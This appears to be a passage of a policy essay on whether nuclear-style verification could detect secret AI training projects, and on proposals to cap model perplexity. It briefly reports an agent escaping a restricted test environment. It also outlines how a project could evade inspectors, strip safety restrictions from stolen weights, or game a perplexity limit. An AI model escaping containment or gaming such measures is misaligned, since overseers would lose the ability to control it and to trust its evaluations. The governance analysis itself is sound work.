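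The difference in speed is at least as important. Nuclear programmes usually take many years, which gives informants time to come forward. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project of either kind has a 20% chance of exposure each year. The chance of detection is then 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) for a ten-year nuclear programme, 28% for an AI project that takes 18 months from the first purchase to the finished model, and 6% for a 100-day run in an existing data centre. Equally skilled investigators could therefore miss most secret AI projects even if they exposed most secret centrifuge plants.

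### The argument in four premises

The case for using the nuclear method on AI can be written as an argument:

1. A secret AI project needs scarce inputs.
2. Those inputs leave traces that outsiders can find.
3. The traces distinguish forbidden work from permitted work.
4. Outsiders find them early enough for other states to respond.

If all four premises are true, open sources and trade data could reveal a secret project in time. The premises are mostly true for nuclear weapons. Centrifuge parts and enriched uranium are scarce, buying and using them leaves records and particles, highly enriched uranium found where it should not be is hard to explain innocently, and a weapons programme takes years. Each premise is weaker for AI, some more so than others.

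### Scarce inputs

Leading chips are scarcer than most nuclear equipment because a handful of companies control their production. But a project needs fewer of them each year to reach a given ability. If the operations required fall by a factor of three annually, a model that takes 29,000 H100s today will take about 9,600 in a year and 1,100 in three. Scher and Thiergart also cite growth of about 1.6-fold a year in the work chips do per watt. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed nearly fivefold each year. A 40-megawatt project would need only about 8 megawatts next year, less than satellites can reliably detect.

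Whether this defeats the premise depends on what governments are afraid of. If the danger is that a rival pulls ahead, a secret project has to keep up with lawful developers, who have the same improvements and far more chips, so scarcity still holds it back. If the danger is a model that can do a particular thing, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, the secret project only has to wait until improvements let it train one with the chips it has. An agreement based on chips can delay such a model but not prevent it. Even Plan A accepts this. Astral Codex Ten expects agreements of this kind to become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model.

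Copied weights are a more direct problem, because the copier needs no large training run. A state that wants an AI industry would still need many chips to serve millions of users, or to train a better model than the one it stole. But a state could need far fewer if it only wants to run a few thousand copies on a military problem, or to do a modest amount of extra training to remove safety restrictions. One treaty draft bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. Just 29 H100s could do that much in 100 days, and no trade analyst will notice so few chips. The first premise therefore fails for copied weights, and governments would have to rely on the developers' own security.

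### Traces that outsiders can find

A developer could also divide the chips among many buildings, since smaller sites need less of the equipment that makes a data centre recognisable. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres but need large cooling plants, often with towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

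The hypothetical state could therefore put its 29,000 chips in 29 buildings that all look ordinary from above. Slow links between the buildings would make training less efficient, but researchers expect that loss of efficiency to shrink.

However, scattering the chips does not hide their purchase, and it involves more people because each building needs deliveries, technicians, a fast connection and a cover story. If each of the 29 buildings has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%. If the chance per building is only 1%, the total is 25%. From one exposed building, investigators could look for the other 28 by finding out who had supplied it and where else that supplier had delivered, as they did with the Khan network. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for satellite surveillance but a much smaller one for trade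 analysis and informants.

### Forbidden and permitted work

The biggest difficulty is that AI chips are general-purpose. A rotor tube made to a centrifuge design has almost no other use, whereas the same H100 can train a forbidden model or answer a student's homework questions, and the invoice would be identical in either case. Power use is also ambiguous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. A steady load of 40 megawatts could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

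Declarations partly solve this problem, because leaving a large site off the list would itself be a breach. The third premise is then true of hidden sites.

Open sources and trade data would not reveal a secret AI project at a declared site unless an insider disclosed it. Devices such as network taps might detect a forbidden training run there, but they are a different method, and no state has yet agreed to install them.

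### Detection in time

The IAEA draws its conclusions for a calendar year and reports them around the middle of the next one. An AI inspectorate on the same timetable could report far too late. If the invented state started its run on 1 January 2027 and finished in April, the report on 2027 would appear in June 2028, 14 months after the run ended.

The technology would have changed a great deal in that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow about 15-fold between the end of the secret run and the report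 on it.

The exact pace depends on the tasks, and a time horizon 15 times as long does not make a model 15 times as dangerous. When METR (2026) updated its collection of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, but both figures are far shorter than a year. Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. A secret project that used AI to do research would need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could reveal it.

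METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how little an outsider may be able to report. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version to avoid helping competitors. Governments that received a similar report about a rival state would have to take its conclusion largely on trust.

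Inspectors can address the timing problem by acting before the annual report. The IAEA already sends alerts to its staff between evaluations and can question a state at any time. Inspectors can also start looking for a secret project long before training begins. If a state needs 18 months to buy servers, prepare a building and train the model, inspectors who noticed the purchases in the first six months would give other governments a year to react. To do that, they would need shipment records within weeks, but some countries publish customs statistics a year late.

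That reply works for new sites but not for a repurposed data centre, where the whole project takes 100 days and no purchase comes first. To give at least 30 days' warning, an inspectorate would have at most 70 days to notice the change, ask for an explanation and judge the answer. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA has up to 60 days just to tell a state what it did during a visit. Only continuous monitoring would be fast enough for declared sites.

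### Perplexity instead of compute

If a limit on operations goes out of date within a year or two, an agreement might do better to limit what models can do. In late 2026 the leaders of two AI companies discussed a way to measure this. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and base shared safety standards partly on it.

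To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each of the N words or word fragments that came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually prefer the term "pretraining loss", which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 2.1.

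Perplexity could be useful in a treaty because a more efficient training method lowers it even if the developer uses no extra chips. A limit on computing operations would not capture that improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

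On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Outsiders could hardly have confirmed that pause from satellite images, because the same data centres can also serve customers.

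Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that stage now accounts for a lot of what models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's view that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

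A treaty that relied only on perplexity would have missed the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could also game the measure. For example, a developer could train a capable model to give the letter Z zero probability. Its perplexity on any test text containing a Z would then be infinite, making it appear useless. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a competent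 third party enforces it, because they think even an incomplete limit would slow development.

Perplexity would be of little use in finding a secret project, because nobody can estimate it from cooling fans or customs records. Inspectors can measure it only once they have the model or a way to test it. A limit on operations is cruder and goes out of date sooner, but an outsider who finds a building and counts its chips can work out how soon it could break the limit. An agreement could use perplexity for declared models and chip counts to search for undeclared sites. Companies waiting at a limit may keep inventing better training methods, which would make both measures less reliable. Larsen and colleagues warn that such methods can leak even if nobody is using them. A secret project that obtained them could train its model with fewer chips than inspectors were looking for.
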